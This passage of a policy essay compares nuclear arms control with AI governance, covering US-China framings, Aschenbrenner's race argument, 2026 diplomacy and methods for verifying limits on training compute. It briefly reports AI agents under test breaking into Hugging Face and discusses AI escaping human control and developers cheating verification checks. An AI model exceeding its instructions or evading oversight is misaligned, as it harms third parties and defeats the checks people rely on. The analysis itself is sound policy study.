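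Agreements that required little of governments could also make later ones easier to accept. Global Governance Forum (2024) describes arms control as an alternative experiment in world order, which governments pursued alongside the arms race and against it. Inspection is the best example of one agreement easing the next. The INF Treaty made it acceptable, and START I, the 1991 treaty that reduced long-range weapons, then brought hundreds of on-site inspections in its first few years, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The world's warheads have since fallen from about 70,000 to about 12,000. But most of the cuts came after the Cold War had ended and hostility had eased, so they do not show that governments would have made them while they still regarded each other as the main enemy.

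### How much can five episodes show?

Six yes-or-no factors can combine in 64 ways, but the table covers only five cases, so several different explanations will always fit. A small loss from cheating may look better than the other explanations simply because it was drawn from the same episodes it is supposed to explain.

The episodes also influenced one another. Negotiators in 1972 followed the 1963 approach to verification, and the INF Treaty drew on years of practice in defining and counting missiles. Some people took part in more than one episode. Nitze argued for the hydrogen bomb in 1949, helped negotiate the ABM Treaty and led the American side in the first INF talks. The episodes are therefore much weaker evidence than five independent experiments with the same results would be.

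Anyone who picks these five years also knows how they ended. The years include famous agreements and failures but leave out long periods when officials talked without result, such as the talks on a complete test ban between 1977 and 1980. Knowing the outcome can also influence the entries, because a check looks workable once a treaty has relied on it for decades, and leaders who signed treaties seem in retrospect to have been more worried than those who did not.

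The choice of countries also matters. South Africa is the only country to have given up atomic bombs it made itself. It built six and dismantled them all around 1990, as the Cold War was ending, soon after its troops had left the war in Angola, and as its white government prepared to negotiate an end to its own rule. The timing is consistent with Sears's view that fear of an enemy is the main obstacle, but a government about to lose power had other reasons not to leave bombs to its successors.

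The comparison cannot rule out that governments started from their interests and chose the framing to suit them. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, a reply to Sears, ask whether security policy made in humanity's name would protect humanity or extend the reach of the powerful. The Soviet Union called for a ban on the bomb when only the United States had it, and China called the test ban a fraud while preparing its own first test. The framing changed little about what either government would have done anyway.

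Interest explains Gorbachev less well. He needed to save money, but he also gave up missiles his generals wanted to keep. It explains Reagan at Reykjavik least well. The United States was ahead in missile defense research, its allies relied on its nuclear weapons, and Reagan had not asked the Joint Chiefs about abolishing them. When Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, heard what he had been willing to discuss, she flew to Washington to talk him out of it.

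## How have the same two framings been applied to AI?

The debate over artificial intelligence has two competing framings much like those of the early nuclear age. In the AI-as-threat framing, very capable AI endangers everyone, no matter who builds it, and governments should slow it down or control it jointly. In the China-threat framing, the danger is that China will take the lead in AI, and an American lead protects against this. By late 2026 senior American officials were using both framings, sometimes in the same interview.

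### The warnings since 2014

Nathan Sears's case study of AI begins in 2014, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about machines that would outthink people at nearly everything, and the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". As with the bomb, scientists were the first to warn of the danger, and they described it as a threat to humanity.

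In March 2023 an open letter asked laboratories for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, but no major laboratory paused. In May hundreds of researchers signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, which called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed it, while their companies continued to develop AI.

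Governments had meanwhile started to treat AI as a competition to win. In 2017 China announced a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, and Vladimir Putin told Russian students that whoever led in the field "will become the ruler of the world". In 2021 an American commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, advised the United States to stay two generations ahead of China in advanced chips. The United States restricted sales of such chips to China in October 2022.

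Sears found no agreement among the great powers that AI endangered humanity. He finished his dissertation too early to consider the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, in which the United States, China and some two dozen other countries recognized that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration would have complicated his account a little, since the leading powers had said much the same thing about the danger, though it did not require them to do anything.

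### The case for getting there first

In *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay published in June 2024, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known argument for an American lead in AI. He thought that by about 2027 AI systems might be able to do the work of AI researchers. Millions of copies could then make a decade of progress in a year, and a country a few months ahead might gain an overwhelming military advantage. He wanted the laboratories to protect their work from Chinese spies, and he expected the American government to take over the effort in a secret project like the one that built the atomic bomb.

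Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what their designers intend, thought the danger of AI was a reason to want a lead. He argued that if the United States were one or two years ahead, it could stop for perhaps six months at the most dangerous point to work on alignment, but that it would fall behind if it stopped for that long with a lead of only two months.

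He considered a treaty unworkable because a government that secretly broke it and raced ahead for a few months could end up far stronger than everyone else. American and Soviet negotiators in 1946 would have recognized this concern. He did expect a bargain eventually. Once China could see that it was going to lose, he thought, the United States should offer it a share of the benefits in return for giving up the race. Nitze had also proposed gaining the upper hand first and then negotiating, in 1950.

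His advice about security is persuasive even to someone who fears only the technology. A trained model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies them has the model. A laboratory that pauses achieves little if another government has already stolen its weights and continues developing the model.

The rest of the argument depends heavily on how long alignment takes. Aschenbrenner thought researchers could probably solve it in the time a good lead would give them. If it takes ten years, neither country is likely to get a long enough lead. The leading country would also have to be willing to pause. A president who had spent years telling Congress that China was the main danger would find it hard to order a six-month halt while Chinese laboratories kept working, and Aschenbrenner offered little on how to make him do it.

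### Does describing a race help to create one?

Critics who drew on Sears replied that Aschenbrenner's forecast could come true partly because people believed it. He told readers that a few well-informed people already saw what was coming and that a government project was inevitable. The critics argued that officials who believed this would fund the project and lose interest in talks, and that Chinese officials who saw them doing so would speed up their own work.

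The critics also thought he had dismissed a pause too quickly. They found his view of China unbalanced, because he was very pessimistic about Chinese cooperation but fairly confident that the race would not end in nuclear war. Yet a government that expected a rival's AI to make its nuclear deterrent useless would have a strong reason to attack before that happened.

Aschenbrenner's defenders reasonably answered that he cannot have started the race, since China's plan and the American chip restrictions both predated his essay, and that a claim that something is inevitable may be correct. The critics' use of Sears is also partly circular. They argued that national framings lead to what he calls macrosecuritization failure, which leaves the danger in place, but their meaning of such a failure already included failing to deal with the danger. The historical connection also has exceptions, such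 as Kennedy, who was still calling communism the main cause of world tension in 1963 when he got a test ban.

Even some people who feared AI more than China agreed with Aschenbrenner on tactics. They doubted that any government would accept a pause and thought only national security officials had enough power to do anything about AI. Critics could point to 1950, when such officials heard scientists' warnings about the hydrogen bomb and decided to build it anyway.

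### How American institutions have described AI

In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) tried to measure how influential Americans talk about the danger. They collected 25 "speech acts" from government agencies, scientific and technical organizations, CNN, and *The New York Times*. Aschenbrenner's essay was one of them. They marked passages with 30 codes, or subject labels, taking some from securitization theory and adding others after a first reading. They then counted how often each code appeared and which codes appeared together.

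"Security" was the most common code, with 1,367 uses, followed by "risk" with 1,135. "Threat" had 383 and "adversary" 255. The pairings are more revealing than the totals:

| Passages also coded as | Risk | Threat | Catastrophic | Adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Control** | 106 | 14 | 41 | 13 |
| **Regulation** | 66 | 7 | 19 | 1 |
| **Militarization** | 27 | 11 | 0 | 18 |

Passages about catastrophe often mentioned control or regulation, and none were coded as mentioning militarization. Passages about an adversary mentioned militarization 18 times and regulation once. The remedies therefore divided much as they had in the 1940s, although some of these counts are small and a few long documents could account for many of the mentions.

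Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells distinguish two ways of making AI a security matter. The threat-based approach is to name an enemy, demand urgent action and justify exceptional measures. The risk-based approach is to describe conditions that could lead to harm and call for precautions, usually through ordinary regulation. They found both in government documents, and an agency's choice seemed to depend on its job. Two of the 25 texts they studied, one of them from the State Department, did not treat AI as a security matter at all. Scientific and technical organizations tended to present AI as a danger to humanity, though not all did.

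The study is better evidence of how the language fits together than of how common it is, because the researchers looked for government documents that discussed AI in connection with security or risk. That sample cannot show how often officials talk about AI in other terms. The article was also first submitted in November 2024, before Donald Trump returned to office.

They recommend the risk-based approach because they think it produces policies that last longer and are easier to share with other countries. But their main White House example, President Biden's executive order of October 2023, lasted only until Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. It had required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. An act of Congress would have been harder to undo, but Congress had not passed one.

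### Two fears in one administration

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts other developers' models. The incident resembled fallout in that an American company's own work, not a foreign enemy, did the damage. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on the industry to coordinate the pace of development and to let in outside evaluators. Later that month Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord, unenforceable in court, on internal controls and outside auditors.

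By then the United States and China had held their first dialogue on AI, during trade negotiations in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). When Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to meet again in November, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) also reports the November deadline, and adds that the White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Trump prefers the term "super intelligence", or SI, to "artificial intelligence".

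Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, described the plan in a speech on November 10. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as wanting to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two governments to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, and he warned against "illusions" about their differences. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead.

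Six days after Bessent's speech, the Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced processors to several countries and made it harder for Chinese companies to rent time on servers abroad that use such chips. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. The Treasury, which was negotiating with China about a shared danger, therefore also helped write restrictions on China as a rival.

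Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. In the same interview, summarized in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he called Chinese models "dangerous" because attackers were using them, and said the best defense was for American laboratories to stay ahead. He saw no conflict between the two positions, and there need not be one, since the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on limits for decades while each tried to build better weapons.

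Trump moved between the framings even faster. At a press conference that day he said of the technology, "Problem is, it may be too super," and announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". He did not say what these would be or when they would apply (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). He also said there that "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd, *Bessent*, 2026). Trump had also told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but that he would oppose rules that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value".

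Trump's remarks in November went further toward the AI-as-threat framing than his remarks in September, but were still far from what some members of Congress and even some people in the industry wanted. On November 22 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay saying he found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, shared it and called for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Trump had just told the Shenzhen summit that the technology was "almost completely good" and that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of it.

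American language about China had also softened by December. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's senior policy official, said the United States was "not pursuing the strangulation of China" and wanted "strategic stability" (The Korea Times, *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says*, 2026). He still insisted on a "favorable balance of power" in the region. The two militaries had held talks that autumn on crisis communication and avoiding dangerous encounters at sea. The reasoning is close to that behind arms control.

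### What Chinese officials have said

Chinese officials have described AI as a shared danger at least as readily as American officials have. In Shenzhen, Xi called for China and the United States to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). His words imply that AI might escape human control, and so present the technology itself as a danger. Vuori found no comparable argument in Chinese statements about nuclear weapons.

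China's government would rather discuss AI rules at the United Nations than settle them with Washington alone. Asked in September whether dialogue with the United States was enough to govern AI worldwide, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the UN should be the "main channel", though China was willing to keep talking to the United States (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). China has more support at the UN than in bilateral talks, much as the United States did in 1946.

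Chinese officials also reverse the China-threat framing, presenting the United States as a threat to China's development. On December 1 the Commerce Ministry accused Washington of trying to suppress Chinese AI through its rules on chips and remote computing. It also objected to American sanctions on Chinese AI start-ups accused of stealing trade secrets, which it said had no factual basis. Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’* reports these complaints among others.

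A skeptic could say that a country behind in chips has an incentive to urge restraint on the country ahead, as the Soviet Union did when it had no bomb. Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind in chips. But China's leaders could also fear AI, because their party works hard to control information at home and would not want systems that nobody can control. Their speeches can't confirm or rule out either motive, and none of these statements committed China to limiting its own laboratories.

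### Which of these steps bind a government?

On the four-degree scale used for the nuclear cases, the main steps of late 2026 compare as follows:

| Step | Framing behind it | What the American government gave up | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Voluntary accord with six companies** | AI as threat | Nothing | Third: written into policy |
| **Dialogue and incident channel with China** | AI as threat | Little so far | Third: written into policy |
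| **Understanding on human control of military AI** | AI as threat | Nothing visible | Second: endorsed |
| **Rule on chip exports and remote access** | China as threat | Sales by American companies, and some Chinese goodwill | Fourth: binding at a cost |

The understanding on military AI is the weakest of these commitments. VOA reported that it did not appear in any written statement after the talks, so the public knows of it from Bessent's account. Two years earlier, Biden and Xi had agreed that people should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House put that in writing. The new understanding is much broader, but almost any army could claim to meet it, because a person usually approves a major operation. Kitsch Liao, a China specialist at the Atlantic Council, told VOA that commanders under pressure might come to rely on a machine's recommendation unless governments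 define which decisions must stay with people. Seven weeks before the Shenzhen meeting, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth had announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones.

The chip rule meets the test, but not completely. It loses American companies customers, and Trump's administration issued it three days before he met Xi, when it had most reason to avoid a quarrel. But the government still lets Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, sell China its second-tier H200 under license. Trump defended selling older chips on the grounds that China would otherwise make its own. An administration that put the danger from China first would presumably have stopped those sales too. The China-threat framing has therefore competed with trade interests, just as the AI-as-threat framing has competed with the wish to win.

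Outside the United States and China, the European Union has gone furthest in legally requiring companies to address the dangers of AI itself. Its AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Europe could accept these rules more easily because most of the developers they affect are American.

The incident channel could eventually require more of Washington and Beijing than anything else they have agreed about AI, because a government that used it honestly would have to tell its main rival when one of its own systems had gone wrong, and perhaps how. Bessent wants prompt warnings about serious incidents, but as of mid-November public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds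 Remain Unclear* (2026). The two governments had set their next round of talks for November 27, the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Had the channel existed in July, American officials would have had to decide whether Beijing needed to know about an attack by OpenAI's agents on an American company.

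## How far do the nuclear findings carry over to AI?

Zaidi and Dafoe wrote their history of the Baruch Plan partly to see what it could teach about governing AI. In 2021 they listed the main ways AI differs from the early bomb, and by late 2026 several of these differences had narrowed.

| How AI differed from the bomb in 2021 | Has this changed by late 2026? |
|---|---|
| **Private companies develop it** | No. Companies still own the leading models, although Washington restricts exports of the chips they use. |
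| **Knowledge of it is public and international** | Partly. Several leading companies keep their best models and methods secret, while others publish theirs. |
| **It has wide economic uses, and newcomers can enter easily** | Partly. Its uses have spread, but building a leading model has become much more expensive. |
| **Its risks are subtle or sound fantastic** | Partly. AI agents have broken into a real company, but experts still disagree about whether AI threatens humanity. |
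| **Accidents are harder to prevent** | No. |
| **Development is harder to verify** | Partly. Researchers have worked out detailed methods, most of them untested. |
| **Its strategic value has no obvious plateau** | No. |

Growing secrecy makes AI more like the bomb than it was in 2021. OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023 without disclosing the model's size or how it was trained. Leading models have become more expensive because companies train each one with far more computing power. The amount has doubled about every six months, as Samar Ansari notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

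Zaidi and Dafoe also thought that today's great powers have more in common, and know more about each other, than the United States and the Soviet Union did. This still holds, and the United States and China have trade to protect on a scale that Truman and Stalin did not. Even while restricting chip exports, the United States set up a Board of Trade with China in 2026 to agree on tariff cuts for $30 billion of goods in each direction, according to The Straits Times.

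### Is there an AI equivalent of fallout?

An AI system that acts outside its instructions resembles fallout because it can harm people in the country that built it even when no enemy intends the harm, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face. Building more capable systems might not reduce this danger, since they could do more damage when they went wrong.

The harm from AI, however, is much harder to measure and trace. Strontium-90 is a single substance that any well-equipped laboratory can detect, and the St. Louis committee could measure it in individual teeth, but AI harm has no comparable unit. A break-in by an AI agent may look like the work of a human hacker, and the records that would show which it was usually belong to the company that built the agent. AI developers can also promise, as Teller did with his "clean" bomb, that more work will produce a safer product. Their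 case is stronger than his because people already use AI to find and repair software flaws, whereas bombs could not remove strontium from milk.

Governments could still adopt a narrow AI rule modeled on the 1963 test ban, which forbade underground tests whose debris crossed a border. The rule would forbid companies to let an AI system under test act on anyone else's computers. Companies could keep developing their systems, just as weapons laboratories kept testing, and victims would often notice violations without inspectors' help. Proving whose system was responsible would be harder than tracing a nuclear test from its radioactive dust.

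A more frightening incident might make leaders readier to accept limits. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that rivals cooperated quickly after the Cuban missile crisis and the September 11 attacks, and suggests that a near miss or terrorist attack involving AI could have a similar effect. But the Berlin blockade and the first Soviet atomic test pushed Truman toward the hydrogen bomb, because Americans blamed Moscow for the danger. If nobody could quickly establish who was behind an AI attack, American officials might well suspect China, especially if the attackers had used a Chinese model.

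### Why civilian uses make agreement harder

A government that wants to limit a technology with both military and civilian uses has two problems. It must be able to tell the military version from the civilian one, and it must consider what else foreign inspectors will learn while they are checking. The second problem grows with the number of uses, because a technology found everywhere gives inspectors a view of much that the agreement does not cover. Past negotiations turned out differently depending on which of these problems they faced:

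| | Few other uses | Many other uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military version easy to recognize** | Long-range missiles from about 1970: limits that each side checked by satellite | Battleships in 1922: limits without inspectors |
| **Military version hard to recognize** | Nuclear plants: limits with inspectors | Satellite weapons in the 1970s and 1980s: no agreement |

Missiles became easier to limit once they looked different from space rockets. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze, partly because the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and space launches. By the time of SALT I, it kept its missiles in silos and launched its space missions on larger rockets from well-known sites. It was still hard to tell from outside what a nuclear plant was used for, but governments could admit inspectors because a power station reveals little about a country's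 armed forces.

The two difficulties that caused the talks on satellite weapons to fail also apply to AI. A company can use the same chips and much of the same code for a chatbot or a system that picks targets, so inspectors would have to examine the software itself. Armies and businesses also use AI for so many purposes that inspectors would learn a great deal about unrelated military and commercial activities. Two governments might therefore want a treaty on military AI but be unable to accept the inspections it required.

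A limit on AI itself would avoid the first difficulty. If no one may train a model above a certain size, inspectors don't need to determine what the model is for. Similarly, under the plan of March 1946, an unauthorized uranium mine would have been a "red light" whatever its purpose. But such a limit would harm the civilian economy more, and inspectors could still learn secrets.

Governments can also restrict what people do with AI, as Trump and Xi did in their understanding on military decisions. Such a rule may not require access to anyone's software, although other governments might discover a violation only after the damage is done.

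### Could anyone check a training run?

Most proposals for checking compliance with an AI agreement start with chips, because training a leading model takes thousands of specialized chips and a lot of electricity. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight such proposals and divides the inspectors' job into three tasks: checking that known chips are not being used to break the rules, bringing newly made chips under supervision, and finding hidden chips.

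Keeping track of new chips is the most promising task. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors, and three companies make the special memory those processors need. Uranium's supply chain was never this narrow, even before prospectors found how common uranium was.

For chips that inspectors already know about, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six methods that could back one another up:

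- security features inside the chips;
- devices that record the data passing between chips;
- sensors that measure such things as power use;
- programs to protect whistleblowers;
- interviews with staff;
- ordinary intelligence work.

A developer would declare what its chips had been doing, and trusted computers would rerun parts of the declared work to confirm that it produced the claimed result. The sensors would show roughly how much work the chips had done in total. If the declared work accounted for all of it, the chips would have had no capacity left for a secret training run. Researchers still have to find out whether a developer could cheat the rerun with specially designed code or data. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic into and out of a cluster of chips as another source of evidence.

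The methods that rely on people could be ready soonest. A government determined to cheat could probably get around the technical methods until researchers improve them. Ansari rated 20 hardware methods and found that those a treaty would need most are the least developed. He cites an estimate that building controls into chips would take 18 months to four years, and getting enough of those chips into use would take another four. If work had started when he published in April 2026, the controls would be in place between late 2031 and 2034. The chip industry may have spread to more companies and countries by then.

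Hidden chips are the weakest point in the comparison. Koopmanschap and Barten expect satellites to find most undisguised data centers with at least 10,000 H100s (the Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit), because a site that size draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment. But a hundred H100s fit in a 12-meter container without noticeable external cooling. Even a site with 100,000 chips might escape detection if a government were hiding it, although concealing it would be difficult.

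How much this matters depends on where an agreement sets its limit. Four of the eight proposals would ban training runs above a certain number of arithmetic operations, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training typically achieves perhaps 40 percent of that. In 100 days, 10,000 hidden chips would therefore do about

10,000 × (4 × 10¹⁴) × (8.6 × 10⁶ seconds) ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations.

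This would break the two stricter limits. The same site would need almost eight years to reach 10²⁷ operations. But 100 chips in a container could break the strictest limit in less than ten months.

The limit on training compute would also have to fall over time, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less. Some researchers have therefore started to study how to restrict that research too. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that such studies could also help people evade the restrictions. Monitoring research would mean keeping track of scientists, which the American consultants of 1946 had hoped to avoid.

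Koopmanschap and Barten considered only technical feasibility. In the nuclear talks, political objections usually came first, since the Soviet Union refused foreign inspectors for decades, regardless of what their instruments could do.

### How much would a secret lead be worth?

The earlier comparison of nuclear cases suggested that a government can accept an imperfect check if it would lose little when the other side cheated. With the invented numbers used there, a government that put the chance of successful cheating at one in ten would accept the limit only if its loss from cheating were below 80. How far this lesson applies to AI depends largely on whether the loss from a violation would be large, as with hiding a few bombs in 1946, or small, as with testing one in space after 1963.

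Aschenbrenner expects that a few months of secret work could put a government far ahead, which would make AI like the bomb in 1946. Zaidi and Dafoe's point about strategic value supports him. More warheads added little once each superpower could survive an attack and retaliate, but nobody has identified a level of AI capability beyond which more would stop being useful. On this view, there is no stable balance to reach, and even a small chance of cheating would be too great to accept.

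The comparison with 1963 depends on China and the United States still having nuclear weapons. A country with much better AI could not safely attack the other unless its systems could find and disable nearly all of the other's weapons. Armies and companies also take years to adopt new tools, which would give a rival time to respond. The 1963 comparison seems the better fit for AI as governments use it today, but it is less certain to hold for systems that could speed up their own development.

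Governments must also consider what they would openly give up. The superpowers generally accepted limits on things they could spare. When they banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere in 1963, for example, no American industry depended on those tests. Some limits on AI would also sacrifice little, such as keeping it away from decisions to launch nuclear weapons. A limit on the most capable models is different because companies expect to earn their revenue from them.

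### Would leaders listen to the experts?

Kennedy, Khrushchev and Reagan all feared nuclear war without trusting the other side, so Trump and Xi would not have to trust each other to agree on AI. It is less clear that Trump fears the technology enough. He has admitted that AI has some bad elements and promised "joint guardrails" with Xi, but he told the Shenzhen summit that the United States would not allow anything that could control or restrain it. Xi has spoken of keeping AI under human control, and Stalin never conceded that much about the bomb. The worst dangers of AI are still forecasts, whereas leaders in the nuclear age had seen photographs of Hiroshima, and even with that fear they took years to reach a treaty.

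AI researchers, like the atomic scientists, have gained attention by warning about something they helped build, but many of them, or their employers, also stand to make a great deal of money from it, unlike the atomic scientists. This can make their warnings more believable, since strict rules might cost them some of that money. It can also make people suspect that large companies want rules that smaller competitors cannot afford. AI researchers also disagree among themselves about more things than the nuclear strategists of the 1960s did. Those strategists were influential partly because they presented governments with a shared theory.

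The atomic scientists also had limited time. Zaidi and Dafoe quote the historian Barton Bernstein, who found that in 1946 American scientists put far more effort into winning civilian control at home than into studying their government's plan for international control. AI researchers busy with domestic laws could likewise give too little attention to international plans.

### Is a lead over China a safety measure?

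Vice President JD Vance said he did not know whether the United States should pause dangerous AI development, because China might not pause too (quoted in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*). The argument for a lead over China, which Aschenbrenner made in 2024, starts from the same doubt. Developers who are well ahead can stop and test a dangerous system, but for those who are level with China or behind, every safety measure risks giving a less careful rival the advantage.

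The test ban gives this argument some support, since Kennedy agreed to it while the United States was well ahead.

But a lead makes people safer only if the leader is willing to use it up, and officials who justify the lead by the danger from China may be unwilling to do that. The same argument has also worked against safety rules. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, technology lobbyists told Congress that strict rules would give America's advantage to China, and China's government also moved away from stricter proposals to avoid falling behind.

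A lead can also make a government overconfident. Many American policymakers did not worry much about an arms race because they were sure they would win it. In 1948 Groves compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, people in wartime Washington joked that the Russians could not deliver an atomic bomb in a suitcase because they did not know how to make a suitcase. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949.

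The country that is behind may also fear an attack. When only the United States had the bomb, several generals argued for using force to keep the Soviet Union from getting it. One of them was H. H. Arnold, who had contributed to *One World or None*. Truman's government did not take their advice, but the Soviet Union could not be sure of that in advance.

A lead over China would also not prevent an American AI system from going wrong in an American laboratory. The lead is therefore a safety measure only if the United States also commits to slowing down at a definite point. It made no such commitment about the bomb while it had the nuclear monopoly.

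### Early control or narrow limits?

People can draw two lessons for AI from this history. One is that governments should seek joint control early, before armies and industries depend on the technology. The other is that rivalry will continue whatever anyone proposes, so governments should negotiate narrow limits within it.

The case for acting early is that an agreement will probably never be easier to reach than it is now, because of the lock-in Rabitz describes. AI companies already have large revenues and political influence, so it is late for an agreement on AI in general, but it is still early for one on systems far more capable than people, because nobody has built such a system. A few companies also still control the supply of advanced chips.

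The obvious objection is that international control failed in 1946. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better-informed policymaking would have saved it. They think success would have required something as drastic as a more accommodating Soviet leadership, or equal military power on both sides. Truman's 1950 decision on the hydrogen bomb is an even closer parallel, because the weapon did not exist yet and he still would not renounce it. Rabitz blames unequal capacities for weak early agreements, and capacities are unequal in AI too, since the United States is well ahead of China in advanced chips.

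Supporters of narrow limits can point out that they did produce treaties. The approach also fits what the United States and China are doing now. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that Bessent announced the understanding on military AI and, in the same interview, said the United States would restrict sales of advanced chips to China. George Chen, a consultant quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, thinks both sides may want to build trust by starting with something easier than AI, such as farm trade.

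The main weakness of this approach is that it is slow. The superpowers took 17 years to get from the Baruch Plan to a ban on some tests, and by then they had thousands of warheads. Deterrence, perhaps with some luck, prevented a nuclear war in the meantime. If a highly capable AI system escaped human control, there might be nothing comparable to contain it while diplomats negotiated. The first limits, such as voluntary audits and an incident channel, could also set the pattern for later agreements, and stricter limits might never follow.

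The two approaches share at least one practical step, a registry of advanced chips and the data centers that hold them. Most of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include a registry of chip locations. Anyone who wants joint control or wants to check a narrow limit would need one. A registry would be a small burden compared with a ban, but the longer governments waited, the less complete it would be, because more chips would have gone to unknown owners.

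Washington and Beijing could not set up a registry on their own, since much of the supply chain is in Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands. Byrnes offended Britain and France when he negotiated directly with Moscow in December 1945, and the allies would have more power to obstruct a deal this time than Britain and France had then. China might also object that a registry would give American planners a list of targets, as the Soviet Union could have said of Baruch's survey. That objection is weaker for the largest data centers, which satellites can already see. It still applies to the smaller ones, which inspectors would most need the registry to find.
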